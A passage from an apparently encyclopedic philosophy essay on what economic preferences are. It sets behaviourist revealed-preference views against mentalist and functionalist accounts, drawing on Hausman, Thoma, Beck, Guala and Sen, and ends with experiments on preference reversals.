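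Filipović therefore prefers to describe options coarsely, by what a person can choose and end up with regardless of the alternatives. Options can still differ in their history. A hundred dollars received as a gift can be a different option from a hundred stolen dollars, because each can be offered alongside anything else. On this view, Maurice's preferences are intransitive but reasonable, and transitivity is required only in some kinds of situation. He can avoid the money pump by accepting the first option that is good enough, as Herbert Simon suggested people often should, instead of always switching to one he prefers. Filipović leaves open which situations call for transitive preferences and which call for a rule like Simon's.

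## The view that preferences are patterns of choice

Erna's refusal of the last apple makes sense only to someone who knows what she cares about. Many economists nevertheless hold that a preference, as economics uses the word, is nothing more than a pattern of choice. Philosophers call this view behaviourism about preferences. It is also one of three things that people mean by "revealed preference theory", which Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates:

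- A research programme: economists construct utility functions from records of choices, as Afriat did, and use them to predict choices from menus they haven't observed.
- A restriction on evidence: economists should learn about preferences only from choices, and ignore what people say, psychological experiments and brain scans.
- A thesis about what preferences are: if an economist states that Ana prefers the bicycle to the tram, this means only that she does or would choose the bicycle in certain circumstances when she could take the tram.

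Afriat's theorem is true whatever preferences are, so economists can use the tools of the research programme without accepting that preferences are patterns of choice. They can also restrict their evidence to choices because choices are the best evidence of preferences, while holding that preferences themselves are something else. The word "revealed" suggests this moderate reading, since what is revealed was previously hidden. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, notes that the moderate reading has always existed alongside the radical one. Samuelson didn't use the phrase "revealed preference" in his 1938 article, but introduced it ten years later.

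This view covers only the technical use of "preference" in economics. A behaviourist can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean that she values it more. Psychologists once applied behaviourism much more widely and tried to replace terms like "hunger" with laws connecting a lack of food to looking for food. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) observe that behaviourism has gone out of fashion in psychology but remains influential in economics. They defend the opposite view, that preferences are as real as electrons.

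### Reasons to leave psychology out

Choices are the main data that economists have. If preferences are patterns of choice, economists can identify preferences without inferring anything about people's minds. Beck replies that this advantage matters little unless the resulting preferences help to predict and explain what people do.

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) is the best-known recent defence of keeping psychology and neuroscience out of economic theory. Econlib (2006) published a comment that finds one of its observations sensible, namely that findings in one field can't contradict another field that is about something else. If economists use "preference" only to describe choices, no brain scan can show that they are wrong about preferences. But the dispute is over whether economic theories are only about choices. Guala thinks that most economists on Gul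 and Pesendorfer's side care more about keeping psychology out than about reviving behaviourism.

The game theorist Ken Binmore imagines a woman called Pandora who chooses *b* over *a*. In his view, economists call *b* preferred, and give it the larger number, because she chooses it. He calls it "the Causal Utility Fallacy" to think that she chooses *b* because it has more utility for her, and he also denies that she chooses it because she prefers it. Vredenburgh (2023) reports in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* that Binmore thinks the theory aims to predict choices, not to explain them.

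Thoma gives a better reason for the view, its generality. People choose out of habit, impulse or duty, or after long calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats, pigeons and non-human primates, whose minds presumably work differently from ours. A theory of consistent choice covers all these cases, while a theory of mental evaluations may cover only agents whose minds work in the way it describes.

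Thoma also argues that people often lack the mental states that a rival theory would ascribe to them. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To give her a single consistent ranking, a theorist must use detailed descriptions such as "coffee on a day without an important meeting". But on the first morning she may never think about meetings. A behaviourist can still ascribe the detailed preference to her, because on that view the preference only describes what she would choose. Beck answers that whatever mechanism produces both choices could count as her preference, even if she is aware of only part of it.

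### Choices people make and choices they would make

Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) includes in an agent's pattern of choice both what the agent does choose and what the agent would choose.

Suppose preferences consist only of actual choices, and someone has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means having chosen it over bran flakes, this person has no preference. If it means never having chosen bran flakes when toast was available, the person prefers toast to bran flakes and also bran flakes to toast. Hausman, who uses this example, rejects both results. Never having faced a choice implies nothing about which option a person prefers.

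Behaviourists therefore do better to include hypothetical choices. Doing so also fits Arrow and Sen's theorem, which covers many menus that nobody will ever offer.

The drawback is that no one can observe a hypothetical choice. An economist who has watched Ana choose the bicycle on fifty mornings must still infer what she would do on the next one. Identifying preferences with choices was supposed to make such inferences unnecessary, but on this version of the view, the observed choices are a small sample of the choices that make up a preference.

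Hausman adds that what Ana would choose depends on her present disposition to choose the bicycle if she believes it is available. He thinks that a disposition that depends on a belief is already a mental preference. A behaviourist can reject this last claim, since we can say that sugar is disposed to dissolve in water without knowing anything about its molecules. But the dispute is then about what kind of state Ana is in rather than what she does.

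### Two diners and a mistaken belief

In an example of Guala's, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio, but wrongly believes it is closed tonight. Someone who looked only at their behaviour would conclude that they have the same preference, and would be surprised if Tony learned that Vesuvio was open and went there instead. If preferences were just choices, knowing where each man went would be enough to know which restaurant he prefers.

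The problem hardly arises in the theory of consumer demand, which usually assumes that shoppers know what they are buying. But it is serious in theories of gambling, insurance and strategy, which represent beliefs separately from preferences and derive choices from both.

It is hard to define beliefs by choices as well, because we can infer from Tony's choice that he thinks Vesuvio is closed only if we already know that he prefers it. Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but only on the assumption that the agent sees each act as the theorist describes it, which was false in Ida's case.

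Thoma's solution is to describe the options as the agent sees them. Tony doesn't think he can eat at Vesuvio, so it isn't on his menu, and his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks it. Her proposal has two conditions:

- The description of the options must fit what the agent believes about them and their consequences, as long as those beliefs are consistent.
- It must include any feature the agent perceives whose presence or absence, in the agent's eyes, would change the choice in some situation.

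The same method helps with people who know all the facts but attend to different ones. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine someone who receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and picks A. This person ignores what is in the files and takes the top one, though an observer might infer a preference for A. On Thoma's approach, the options are "the top file" and "the bottom file".

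Thoma calls this a limited mentalism. On this view, economists must make claims about what people believe but not about what motivates them, and a preference is still just a pattern of choice.

Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, because Vincent chose Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Vesuvio and Tony chose it when he thought he couldn't. Nobody could see this difference by watching them walk in. Hausman also suspects that economists who work out what people believe will rely on assumptions about what those people want. Thoma could answer that economists don't need a theory of how to discover beliefs, just as they don't need a theory of how to read price tags.

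Beck objects to the second condition, arguing that the obvious reason to include only the features that would change the agent's choice is that the agent's preferences respond to them. On that reasoning, Thoma's rule requires the same information as Dreier's, which distinguishes options by what the agent cares about, and differs only in avoiding the word "preference".

This is a fair point about the information, but it doesn't show that Thoma's position is incoherent. The condition mentions only beliefs and choices, and someone can apply it without taking a view on why the agent chooses differently. The point does show that she has given up much of what made behaviourism attractive. Tony's mistake rules out the version in which preferences are patterns in observable behaviour. It also rules out restricting the evidence to choices, since the easiest way to find out why he went to Bella Napoli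 is to ask him. Thoma can still claim that preferences are patterns of actual and hypothetical choice among options as the agent understands them.

Feelings can be evidence too. In another of Guala's examples, two men, Vincent and Tony, give no money for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Vincent hates such fairs, while Tony expects nobody else to give and regrets that there will be no fair. Beck points out that Tony's regret suggests he would give if others did. A behaviourist can agree that he would, but she has more difficulty explaining why regret is a sign of it. She could say only that people who express such regret usually give when others do, whereas a mentalist can say that the regret shows what Tony wants.

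### Explaining a choice by a pattern

If preferring falafel to kebab just means choosing it over kebab, then "she chose the falafel because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Binmore accepts this consequence, but economists often cite preferences to explain what people do.

Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection assumes the wrong view of explanation. Scientists can also explain an event by unification, which means showing that it fits the same pattern as many others. Ana's ride this morning is one of hundreds that a single ranking covers, and the ranking isn't the same thing as any one of them, so the explanation isn't circular. The economist Ian Little made a similar point in 1949. He thought a map of England explains the terrain even though its makers drew it from the terrain alone.

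Thoma describes this as a "thin kind of explanation", and that seems right. We can infer from Ana's ranking that today's ride wasn't a whim, but not whether she cycles for the exercise or to save the fare, so we can't use it to predict what she will do when the tram becomes free.

Beck argues that preferences in economics must do more than this, and considers whether behaviourists could treat one choice as the cause of another. Suppose someone chooses coffee over tea, and also chooses a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea, as the independence axiom requires. To test whether the first choice causes the second, we can imagine changing only the first, perhaps by pushing her hand so that it lands on the tea. Whatever made her reach for the coffee has not changed, so she will still choose the coin toss for coffee. The two choices go together because something else causes both. A behaviourist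 could reply that a real change to the first choice would also change this common cause, but then it is unclear how her view differs from the view that preferences are inner states.

According to Beck, a utility function explains a large set of choices by ruling out mechanisms that could not have produced them all. Suppose an observer sees Thoma only on quiet mornings and concludes that she always ranks coffee above tea. This conclusion summarizes her actual choices perfectly, but it is false as a claim about what produces them, because the same mechanism would make her choose tea before an important meeting. The example is a good objection to identifying preferences with actual choices, but it is less effective against identifying them with hypothetical choices. That view also implies that the observer is wrong, since Thoma would choose tea before a meeting.

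In her later paper, Vredenburgh offers a causal defence, which starts from Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two groups, which she calls dogs and cats, live on a grid. Each animal stays put if the share of its own kind among its neighbours reaches some threshold, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty cell that meets the threshold. When the groups are about the same size, segregated neighbourhoods form if the threshold is above one third, but not if it is lower.

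The "preference" here is only a rule for staying or moving. Real people might follow such a rule because they are racist, feel uneasy among strangers, or want to live in a mixed area as long as at least 40% of their neighbours are like them. Changing the threshold would change the pattern of housing whatever their motive, so the rule can be a better explanation than any one motive. The model leaves out house prices, incomes and discriminatory institutions, so by itself it shows only how segregation could arise.

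Vredenburgh concedes that a psychological explanation is often better for a single person's choice. If we know why someone moved, we can predict how they would respond to an option they have never faced. Her defence therefore rescues the hypothetical version of the thesis for explanations of what large groups do, but leaves it with only thin explanations of what one person does. Even for groups, the model works equally well if the thresholds describe what people want. The model gives economists a reason not to mention the mind when they explain what groups do, but no reason to think that preferences aren't in the mind.

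### Elections, seasons and other people's moves

Some preferences, like Ana's for dry mornings, are about things the person can't choose. Rubinstein and Salant mention preferring one season to another, and preferences about what one would do as emperor of Rome. A voter chooses whom to vote for but not who wins, and Hausman argues that the preference about who wins explains the vote. Someone's past votes help predict their vote between new candidates only because they are evidence of which policies and personalities the voter prefers.

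Game theory depends on such preferences throughout. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of two players who each choose one of two actions and want to choose the same one. Suppose Ana and Ravi must each go to the cinema or the museum without being able to talk. Ana most prefers that they both go to the cinema, then that they both go to the museum, and she is indifferent between the two ways they could miss each other.

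She would go to the cinema if she knew Ravi was there, and to the museum if she knew he was there. These choices reveal that she would rather meet him at either place than miss him. They don't reveal that she prefers meeting at the cinema to meeting at the museum, because she can't choose where Ravi is.

Letting her be unsure where he is doesn't help. Each of these tables gives Ana's utilities for the four outcomes.

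| First version | Ravi at the cinema | Ravi at the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at the cinema | 2 | 0 |
| Ana at the museum | 0 | 1 |

| Second version | Ravi at the cinema | Ravi at the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at the cinema | 2 | 3 |
| Ana at the museum | 0 | 4 |

The second version adds 3 to Ana's payoff in both outcomes in which Ravi is at the museum. She gets that extra 3 whatever she does, so it can't affect her decision. In both versions, going to the cinema is better for her by 2*p* − (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that Ravi is there, so she goes whenever *p* is above one third. Yet she would rather they both went to the cinema in the first version and to the museum in the second. An observer couldn't work out which of these preferences she has from any choice she could make in this game.

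Economists need to know which is true to say whether the players could both be better off. If Ana and Ravi both have the first set of preferences and end up at the museum, each would prefer that they had both gone to the cinema, so economists call the outcome inefficient. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues more generally, against Gul and Pesendorfer, that standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices can reveal, and that it makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices.

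Beck uses the prisoner's dilemma to make a related objection. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. We explain why they defect by how they rank the outcomes, but neither player can choose an outcome. A behaviourist can infer some of this ranking from hypothetical choices. If a player would defect when certain that the other would cooperate, that choice reveals a preference for exploiting the other over cooperating with them. But no choice in the game reveals the preference for mutual cooperation over mutual defection, and the game is a dilemma only if the players have that preference.

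The behaviourist can look outside the game and ask what Ana would choose if she could decide where both of them went, or what a voter would choose if pressing a button decided the election. This may work for Ana. It is less convincing for the voter, who may want a candidate to win and still refuse to press the button, because winning an election differs from being installed by one person. The hypothetical choice then offers a different outcome from the one the voter wants. For preferences about seasons, the behaviourist has to imagine powers that nobody has, and it is hard to see how we could know what a person would do with them without already knowing what that person wants.

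A more modest behaviourist could apply the thesis only to things that people can choose. That would cover most of the theory of consumer demand, but the payoffs in game theory and much of welfare economics would need another account of preference.

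## The view that preferences are mental states or dispositions

If preferences are in the mind, it is easy to understand how Ana can prefer dry mornings without being able to choose the weather. Hausman gives the best-known account of this kind. In his view, a preference in economics is a total subjective comparative evaluation:

- It is an evaluation because it is a ranking that influences what a person chooses.
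- It is comparative because it ranks one option against another, which a desire does not.
- It is subjective because it ranks the options as the person understands them, and so depends on what the person believes about their features and consequences.
- It is total because it takes into account everything the person considers relevant to the choice.

### Five assumptions about preferences

Hausman reaches this definition by asking what preferences would have to be like for economists' assumptions about them to be at least roughly true. Textbooks usually state completeness and transitivity as axioms. Hausman finds three more assumptions that economists rely on, mostly without stating them:

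- Context independence: how a person ranks two options does not change with the circumstances or with what else is available.
- Stability: a person's preferences stay much the same over the period an economist is studying.
- Choice determination: people who know what their options are never choose one when they prefer another.

Choice determination implies that preferences, together with beliefs, move people to act, whereas a detached opinion about what is valuable need not. It also implies that only beliefs and constraints can influence a choice without influencing the person's preferences. If a promise could make Ana choose an option she ranked lower, her ranking would not determine her choice, so her ranking must already reflect the promise.

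Completeness and transitivity make preferences comparative, and context independence restricts what they can be about. In Hausman's example, Jack might want two scoops of ice cream instead of one, but not after a large dinner, on a diet, or in an elegant suit. Strictly speaking, he can therefore have preferences only between complete states of the world that differ in how many scoops he eats, not between one scoop and two.

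Nobody could rank all such states, and Hausman treats the assumptions as idealisations. They may be nearly true of someone choosing a car from a shortlist. People whose preferences violate them still have preferences, because the assumptions describe a model of choice and do not define "preference".

Choice determination is nevertheless a strong assumption. It seems to fail when someone lights a cigarette while believing that, all things considered, she ought not to. Hausman must say either that the assumption is false of her or that she ranked smoking higher in her total ranking. He accepts that his concept of preference is poorly suited to studying how people deliberate, but defends it as a sensible choice for explaining and predicting what they do.

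### Preferring something and being better off with it

Suppose Ana has promised a bus driver who is on strike that she will stay off the buses. Today the bus would be warmer and cheaper, but she takes the tram. In ordinary speech she might say that she would prefer the bus but has promised not to take it. On Hausman's account she prefers the tram, because her total ranking reflects the promise. Her ranking by warmth and cost alone is only a partial one.

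A total ranking need not be careful. It can rest on a whim or ignorance, and the person can abandon it as soon as they think again.

A person can also prefer something without believing that she will be better off with it. Hausman imagines Abigail, who wants the Republicans to win a majority in the Senate and knows that the result will not affect her own interests. Her attitude is not contradictory. So an economist would be mistaken to infer from Ana's ride that the tram was better for her.

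Sen thought that a single concept of preference encouraged such mistakes. His essay *Rational Fools* (1977) criticises Edgeworth's principle that every agent acts only from self-interest, which *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes. Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that Sen's argument depends on distinguishing narrow self-interest from sympathy and commitment. Someone who helps a torture victim because the thought of torture makes them ill acts from sympathy, since the victim's suffering makes them worse off too. Someone who feels no worse but acts to stop torture because they think it is wrong acts from commitment.

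Economists can accommodate sympathy fairly easily by letting one person's welfare depend on another's, so Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, considers sympathy less of a threat to the orthodox theory than commitment. Commitment separates what people choose from what benefits them, and Sen thought it involved choosing against one's preferences. He accepted self-interest as a workable assumption about purchases of private goods, but not about public goods such as roads and parks.

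Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is angry when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the apple he has.

If sympathy would have led the first boy to take the small apple, he has lost nothing, so Sen takes his anger as a sign of commitment. But the boy may follow a norm of leaving the larger piece for others, and be angry because his friend broke that norm. Peacock describes such an explanation and reports that the economist Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the story illustrates commitment. Hausman could also treat "the small apple, chosen out of politeness" and "the small apple, left over by someone greedy" as different options, much as one can redescribe Erna's apple.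 The boy may then prefer the first option to the large apple, and the large apple to the second.

In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complains that economists use one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise what he thinks should be done and describe what he does. He writes that a person who has no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

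Hausman agrees that one ordering can't do all of this. He uses it only to explain choices and denies that it measures welfare. In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, Hausman (2005) argues that economists can better address Sen's concerns by using a single concept of preference and studying the many things that shape it. Sympathy and commitment would then be among the causes of Ana's preferences, and economists could keep a simple theory in which beliefs, constraints and preferences determine choice.

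Much of this dispute is about where to record the same facts. Both sides can say that Ana gave up a warm bus to keep a promise. Hausman's approach is simpler for predicting her choices, while Sen's makes her sacrifice harder to overlook.

Guala suggests that a commitment's main effect is to make behaviour less sensitive to costs and benefits. The theory of choice still applies to an honest official if a large enough bribe would tempt them, but not if no bribe could.

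### Does economics describe a process of evaluation?

Hausman wrote that a complete and transitive ranking could come only from an exhaustive comparison of the options, which economists leave out of their models. Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are*, objects that this commits economists to a psychological theory they don't hold. The economists who built the post-war theory took preferences as given and refused to explain where they came from. Those who do model how preferences form and change don't describe people weighing every consideration. Angner adds that cognitive science has fairly conclusively refuted the idea that preferences are evaluations this demanding.

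Hausman replies that he never meant to attribute such a theory to economists. He argues that there could be no theory of how people produce a complete ranking of everything, since nobody has such a ranking. When he calls preferences evaluations, he means only that they are rankings that influence choice, wherever those rankings come from. He concedes that some of his wording invited Angner's reading. But he does not defer to the post-war economists, because he thinks they were wrong to ignore the difference between preferences and choices when their own work depended on it.

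This answers most of Angner's objections, but it makes "evaluation" mean much less than it seemed to. If a habit can produce an evaluation, a person can prefer one thing to another without ever having judged the first to be better.

Angner and Hausman also disagree about whether economists need a definition of preference at all. Angner thinks they don't. He credits Hausman with describing a useful model of the theory, by which he presumably means one kind of thing that could satisfy the axioms.

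Hausman thinks defining preferences helps economists avoid trivial explanations, because it reminds them that preferences between actions depend on preferences between consequences and on beliefs about how likely those consequences are. This is a good reason not to define preferences as choices, but less clearly a reason to define them as evaluations, since an economist could use preferences between consequences without saying what preferences are.

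### Coffee on quiet mornings

Thoma argues that people often lack the mental states that an account like Hausman's requires. In her example, she drinks coffee on a quiet morning and tea before an important meeting. She isn't indifferent between the drinks, since on either day she would have chosen the same one even if her flatmate had mislaid it and she had to look for it.

For a single ranking to fit her choices every morning, the descriptions of the options may have to include the meeting, the quality of the coffee, whether she is running late, and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

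People ordinarily have attitudes to simpler things, such as the taste of coffee. On the quiet morning, Thoma thinks only about still being tired. It therefore seems wrong to say that she has an attitude to such a detailed option, even though she would have chosen tea if there had been a meeting.

A mentalist might reply that the attitude is unconscious. Thoma answers that psychologists don't generally need such attitudes to explain choices. A simple feeling about coffee can lead someone to choose it fairly directly. In a model called decision field theory, a person attends to one feature of an option at a time, combines the results, and chooses once the total reaches a threshold. The person never needs an attitude to all the relevant features together. Psychologists have also found that people often form detailed evaluations only when someone asks for them.

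A person may not need a detailed evaluation to keep her choices consistent from one morning to the next. She might have learned to stop and think about caffeine when she has a meeting, and otherwise follow her taste. Thoma is willing to call this an unconscious weighing process, but sees no reason to suppose that the process must first produce a detailed attitude when it could produce the choice directly.

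Her choice on the quiet morning is intentional and rational. A full description of making coffee would include leaving the house five minutes later, which she foresees but doesn't intend. She can choose coffee for a reason, and do what best serves her desires, without forming a view about the whole outcome. An account that covers only people who form such a view would leave out many sensible choices.

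Thoma also thinks that detailed attitudes would explain very little. Suppose a child swaps one picture card for another and says that she preferred the new one. An adult who asks why wants to know whether the card is prettier, completes a set or helps in a game. These are simple attitudes, and a researcher can infer them as easily from a pattern of choices as from a pattern of mental preferences.

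### Two replies to Thoma

Hausman answers that the problem at hand determines how much detail economists need. To explain the choices on the two mornings, they can distinguish drinks before a meeting from drinks on other days and ignore everything else. The resulting preferences still depend on context, but context independence was always an idealisation. He adds that choices are no more finely divided than mental preferences. An economist who had watched Thoma for months might still be surprised when she drank tea on a quiet day because of a sore throat.

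The first point seems right about how economists work. The second is effective against someone who identifies preferences with actual choices, but less so against Thoma, who includes hypothetical ones. What the person in the example would drink with a sore throat is part of the pattern of choices Thoma has in mind, whether or not anyone has observed it. And if the detailed preferences are idealisations, Hausman has shown only that it is useful to proceed as if the person had them on the quiet morning, not that she did.

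Beck goes further and claims that she does have them. Thoma assumes that mental preferences would have to resemble the desires of everyday psychology, such as a taste for coffee, but Beck sees no reason for this. Everyday psychology is vague about what most desires do. For example, it doesn't specify how someone who wants the government to do more about climate change behaves. Many philosophers rely on scientific theories to determine which mental states there are and what they do, and economic theory could play this role for preferences. Beck can therefore count the whole mechanism behind the agent's choices as her preference. She has this mechanism every morning, even when the part that responds to meetings is inactive.

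Thoma's objection about the extra step between weighing and choosing would still apply. Beck replies that it proves too much. Suppose someone carefully compares coffee with tea, concludes that coffee is better overall, and drinks it. If we explain this one choice by saying that she preferred coffee, we learn hardly more than in the case of the tired drinker. So if the objection succeeds, it counts against explaining single choices by preferences of any kind, not just by preferences the chooser is unaware of.

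Thoma could accept much of this, since she too thinks that citing a preference adds little to the explanation of a single choice. The disagreement is about whether a mechanism that nobody has examined should be called a mental state.

### Whatever plays the right role

Philosophers who think preferences are mental states are usually functionalists. They identify a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of or how it feels, much as we call something a clock because it keeps time, whether it contains gears or a quartz crystal. Dietrich and List apply this idea to economics. In their example, Franz leaves his office for a café because he has a preference for coffee and believes that the café has some and the office doesn't. His beliefs represent the world to him, and whatever state motivates him to act counts as his preference.

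They also give an argument that preferences are real, which has three premises:

1. Our best theories of economic decisions need something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In any normal science, we should provisionally accept that something is real if our best theory needs it, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theory.
3. Economics is a normal science.

One way to find out what a theory needs is to consider every acceptable way it could be true and ask what they all have in common. The standard theory of particle physics could not be true without the Higgs boson, so physicists had reason to accept the particle before they detected it. Similarly, nearly every theory in microeconomics contains a relation that ranks outcomes and motivates choices.

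Dietrich and List then need to show that what plays this role is something in the mind. For this, they think it is enough that playing the role is a sign of a mental state. They don't claim that it is all there is to being a mental state, because some mental states may also have a felt side. They also allow that economists describe preferences in a simplified way, as physicists do when they describe a planet.

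A behaviourist will probably object to the first premise that the preference relation only summarises choices. Dietrich and List accept that in the simplest case, where a person's choices are perfectly consistent and involve no risk, choices determine a single ranking and the dispute is mainly metaphysical. The dispute matters more when several explanations fit the same choices. They discuss a version of Sen's example in which a guest takes the medium apple when there are three sizes, and the small one when the large one is gone. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking approval, or ranking apples together with the menus they come from. These explanations predict different answers to questions, and perhaps different behaviour when nobody is watching, so it makes sense to ask which is true even if we can't tell from the choices at dinner.

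The argument also depends on the quality of the theories it relies on. Experimenters have found many violations of the standard axioms, though most of the theories economists have proposed in response still contain preferences. Dietrich and List accept that theories in which people follow simple rules of thumb, or stop at the first option that is good enough, are serious competitors. If one of these proved to be the best theory and contained no overall ranking, their argument would no longer support the existence of preferences.

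They do not expect neuroscience to replace preferences, because functionalists can discover what plays a given role without knowing which neurons are involved.

### How much does functionalism add?

Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, argues that this indifference to the brain creates a dilemma. He imagines Eve, who has a utility of 100 for hearing the band Aerosmith and 80 for hearing Beyoncé, and who thinks there is one chance in four that the top card of a pack is a diamond. She therefore values playing Beyoncé if the card is a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise at 95, and the reverse at 85. According to a functionalist, Eve has three inner variables, whatever they consist of, whose values combine in this way to produce her choices.

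It is difficult to say what counts as a variable. "Solid, liquid or gas" is a real variable, but "a red solid or a blue liquid" seems an artificial grouping. Suppose functionalists allow any grouping, and consider the claim that growing up among Aerosmith fans would give Eve a high utility for Aerosmith and lead her to choose it, while growing up among Beyoncé fans would give her a low utility for Aerosmith and lead her to choose Beyoncé.

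A behaviourist accepts only that the first upbringing would lead her to choose Aerosmith and the second Beyoncé. But each upbringing can affect her choice only by putting her brain in some state. So we can call whatever brain states the first kind of upbringing produces "high utility", however little they have in common, and call those the second kind produces "low utility". The functionalist's claim is then true whenever the behaviourist's is, so it adds nothing about Eve.

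Functionalists can avoid this by restricting what counts as a variable, perhaps by requiring that all the states involve the same brain region. But then they are making a risky claim about the brain, which they hoped to avoid.

Functionalists may be able to take a position between the two by requiring that the states work in similar ways without saying where they are. They would still have to explain what kind of similarity matters, which is hard to do without some commitment about how brains work.

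Clarke raises a second problem. If utility is a real variable, it must be able to take other values. A functionalist must therefore say that, for any ranking of the parties, some intervention on a voter's brain would make her adopt it, even if it put a centrist first, a neo-Nazi second and a social democrat last. Clarke doubts that anyone's choices are so malleable. This problem seems less serious than the dilemma, because he means interventions that are possible in principle, and it is hard to rule out what someone with unlimited control over a brain could do. Functionalists could also say that some combinations of utilities are impossible for a human being.

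He also asks which parts of a preference's role economists care about. Eve's utilities might help cause disappointment as well as choices, and might change depending on who she spends time with. If economists want to know about her emotions for their own sake, her report that she wasn't disappointed to miss Aerosmith is direct evidence about her utilities. If they care only about choices, they must first show that such reports help predict what she will choose. The more effects functionalists include in the role, the more their view differs from behaviourism, but the less likely any one state is to have them all.

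### Committees, crabs and robots

Guala accepts that preferences are inner causes of choice but denies that they are always mental. He takes them to be dispositions that depend on beliefs. Just as salt has some property that makes it dissolve in water, an agent with a preference has some property that leads it to make certain choices when it has certain beliefs. Guala calls that property the causal basis of the preference.

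The causal basis of a preference can vary even within one person. Suppose Tony was once ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, his stomach turned. The second time, he felt nothing but remembered the illness. The third time, he refused it out of habit. It is useful to say that he had the same preference throughout, although a different process produced each refusal.

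Such an explanation has limits. Saying that opium has the power to make people sleep, for example, doesn't explain why it does. Guala therefore separates explaining behaviour by preferences from explaining the preferences themselves. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, does some of both. Its utility function measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person already has, and falls more steeply for losses than it rises for gains. Guala thinks this function describes a disposition, as utility functions in older theories do. Kahneman and Tversky use psychology to explain why the function has this shape.

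For some agents, the explanation of the shape isn't psychological. Consider a hiring committee whose three members rank the candidates as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| Member 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| Member 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

If university rules require the committee to compare candidates two at a time by majority vote, it chooses Smith over Jones, Jones over Brown, and Brown over Smith, each by two votes to one. These preferences form a cycle, like those of the person who compared flats on rent, light and quiet. That person used a shortcut to save mental effort, and might stop using it if someone presented the flats differently. But the committee's cycle comes from its voting rule, so the university would have to change the rule to remove it.

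Economists have always applied the theory to households too, so committees are not a marginal case. In one of Guala's examples, a husband prefers the mountains and his wife prefers the sea, so the family divides each holiday equally between the two places. The family prefers an equal mixture, although neither spouse does.

Biologists apply the theory to animals too. When laboratory mice have to work for different kinds of water, their behaviour fits a demand curve. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. Guala regards these as preferences in the full sense, because the animals' behaviour changes systematically as incentives change. He extends the point to jellyfish and robots, and recommends "sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

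A functionalist can agree with nearly all of this and still call the committee's preferences mental states, because they play the right role. Guala replies that this would make the word "mental" nearly useless to economists, whose debate about mentalism is about whether to use the psychology of human decisions. He adds that no single science of the mind explains the preferences of people, crabs and committees. Guala describes the economists' debate fairly, but this doesn't show that functionalists are wrong about what mental states are.

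Hausman has accepted Guala's point. He now says that his account covers only human preferences, and that committees, other animals and robots can also have preferences, with a different causal basis. His view is therefore less general than behaviourism, and Thoma counts this difference in behaviourism's favour. But Guala's view is as general as behaviourism and still treats preferences as causes.

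To be this general, the account must count as "belief" any information that affects an agent's behaviour. Guala accepts this for committees. A committee may have to ignore a fact that every member knows, because the rules don't allow it into the candidate's file. It is harder to say what a jellyfish believes in this sense.

Ana's preference for dry mornings is also harder for Guala to explain than for Hausman. If her preference is a disposition to choose, Guala, like a behaviourist, has to imagine her choosing the weather. He could instead count other dispositions as part of the preference, such as being pleased by a good forecast or moving somewhere drier if she gets the chance. That seems a natural way to extend the account for people, but a committee has no feelings about the weather, and it is difficult to know whether a crab does.

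## Whether people have settled preferences

Most theories assume that a person has preferences before anyone asks about them, and that different ways of asking uncover the same ranking. Someone who prefers one bet to another should then choose it and also put a higher price on it. But for some pairs of bets, people regularly choose one and price the other higher.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

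| | Win | Lose | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of six pairs. About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but 127 students (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose. These ratings were just as high for the choices their prices later reversed, so indifference doesn't explain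 the result.

These bets were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic had another 14 students play similar ones for money on a roulette wheel. Each student made every choice and named every price three times, and was reminded of the first two answers before giving the third. Six students reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. Their transcript of an interview shows that one student chose a 35-in-36 chance of 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 all three times. But he priced the first bet at 400 points each time, and the second at 500, 650 and 550.

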